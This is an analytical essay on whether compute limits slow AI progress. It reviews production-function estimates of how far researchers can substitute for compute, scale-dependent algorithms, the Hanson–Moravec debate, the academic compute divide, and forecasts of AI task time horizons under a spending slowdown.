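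METR's conclusion about training compute does not settle how much compute Anthropic used for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With the same research compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If research compute also quadruples, progress speeds up fourfold. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase compute along with productivity, and that accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

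### Can researchers replace compute?

Hanson told Moravec that the argument about hardware lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers would produce with given computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate one. Their formula combines research compute K and labour L into research effort F:

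F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace it. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many people or AI systems are added. The next table illustrates this with equal weights (γ = 0.5) and fixed compute.

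| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 16× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

All three values come from their results. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 (27 firm-years) and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The firms bought much more compute per person, which gave σ = 2.58 and suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

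In a second version of the model, researchers need to run experiments nearly as large as the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. This version gave σ = –0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run more large experiments.

Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ in the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. The second version is even less reliable because it assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute. Firms rarely disclose research compute, so Whitfill and Wu based this ratio on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A fixed ratio implies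 that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

How long an idea waits depends largely on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Some algorithms are hardly worth using until training runs get big. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A small laboratory that tested it would see a gain of 10%, perhaps within the noise, and might well drop it. Such ideas wait for more compute, and their inventors may not know that a larger run would show their value.

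Davidson thinks this matters little for whether AI could keep improving itself on fixed hardware. He guesses that companies compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's, and that training compute might triple in that time. In his example, the measured gain is about 3.3-fold, and would still have been 2.5-fold without the extra compute. This is reassuring for algorithms that improve steadily with scale, but less so for an idea that shows no benefit until compute is 1,000 times larger.

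*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that laboratories use for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. A shortage of any one of these could hold up progress if the other inputs cannot make up for it. A company with a million AI researchers might therefore have a long queue of promising ideas and too few chips to test them on.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

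In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec which computers he meant when he said that AI had stayed near 1 MIPS for 30 years. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, laboratories could have sped up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the largest computer in the field, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had anything faster than 1 MIPS.

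Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer. Giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have increased their computing power 100-fold, equal to about seven years of progress if power doubled every year. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. A few laboratories did get Connection Machines, but they were awkward to use. In 1992 Moravec could get only about 40 MIPS out of one with 4,096 processors, while the computer on his desk ran at 20 MIPS.

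Moravec then worked out an example in which a thousand researchers each earn $100,000 a year and have a computer that costs the same amount and does 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and computing power per dollar doubles every year, so they reach it in year 20. If only ten researchers share the whole computing budget, they have enough power in year 14. Moravec left out the salaries of the other 990, which would nearly double that budget and save another year. But because "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", he did not expect ten people to manage enough trial and error.

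The leading AI companies can now afford both more researchers and bigger computers, but most researchers elsewhere cannot. *The De-democratization of AI* (Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, large technology firms and the 50 top-ranked universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while universities ranked below 200 lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this to a "compute divide". They inferred the role of compute from the content of papers, so top universities' other advantages, such as links with companies, may explain part of the gap.

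The gap in hardware has since widened. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University found that only about 10% had access to H100s, two years after the chip's release. The same team retrained a language model with a billion weights in 18 days on 4 GPUs, while its original developers had used 64 GPUs for 3 days. With careful programming, a small group can therefore still train a model of this size, but GPT-3 is more than 100 times larger.

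A growth rate of 0.3 may therefore be too high for a university group. Cloud prices for H100s rose in the autumn of 2026, so a fixed rental budget bought less computing. Academics can avoid some of the cost by starting from models that companies have released for free. This helps with ideas about how to use or improve existing models, but much less with ideas that require training a different kind of network from scratch. Ideas that run badly on chips optimised for today's networks may wait even longer.

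Companies also have good commercial reasons to turn down risky ideas. A manager with 10,000 GPUs can give them to a method that has worked for years or to one that might need 1,000 times more compute before anyone knows whether it works. The AlexNet team needed nobody's approval to buy two gaming cards, but an equally ambitious project in 2026 might need a company's approval.

### Using past lags in forecasts

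Convolutional networks took 23 years to succeed on a large scale, so forecasters might expect today's untested ideas to take decades too. Others argue that such lags no longer apply, because AI companies can now buy the compute they need. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. On this view, an idea that looks profitable will wait only as long as it takes to get the chips.

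The opposing view is that spending cannot keep outgrowing the economy, so growth in compute will fall back to the pace of chip improvement. Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year for T more years and then at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, or about 35% annually. If the slowdown comes before compute has grown 1,000-fold, the total wait for that much growth is T + (6.9 – 0.92T)/0.3 years.

| Years until spending stops growing | Wait for 1,000 times the compute |
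|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years |
| 2 | 19 years |
| 4 | 15 years |
| 6 | 11 years |
| 8 or more | 7.5 years |

Each extra year of fast growth shortens the wait by about two years. Even if the boom lasts four more years, the largest ideas would still wait until the early 2040s.

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, and that algorithms improve through experiments that use compute E:

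dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experimental compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute, E, grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β)n. Training compute, C, also grows at n, so effective compute, A × C, grows at (1 + λ/β)n. The horizon is assumed to be a power of effective compute because it has grown exponentially along with compute. Its growth rate is then proportional to n, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

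They tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider the test decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown.

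These dates already look too late. When Whitfill and colleagues made the forecast in November 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. A year later, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If that pace continues, horizons will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027, before the forecast slowdown begins.

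The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the model. Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. Either compute for experiments grew much faster, as Tadepalli suggests, or AI has begun to do enough of the research to matter, which the model assumes does not happen. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, that more work on algorithms would partly compensate, and that substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours. A compute slowdown in 2028 would therefore probably cause a shorter delay than Whitfill and colleagues estimated, unless experiments turn out to be as hard to replace as the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model implies.

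The growth in compute that earlier ideas needed is more useful for forecasting a particular idea than the number of years they took, because it can be converted into a price. If an idea works on a small scale today for $1,000 and needs 14,000 times as much compute, as the transformer did before GPT-3, the larger version costs $14 million, which many companies could pay now. If it needs 7 million times as much, as convolutional networks did, it costs $7 billion, which only a few could pay, though they could still do so after spending stopped growing. If an idea already costs $10 million to try and needs another factor of 14,000, the larger version costs $140 billion, and a company willing to spend $10 billion would have to wait almost nine years for better chips to bring the price down to that.
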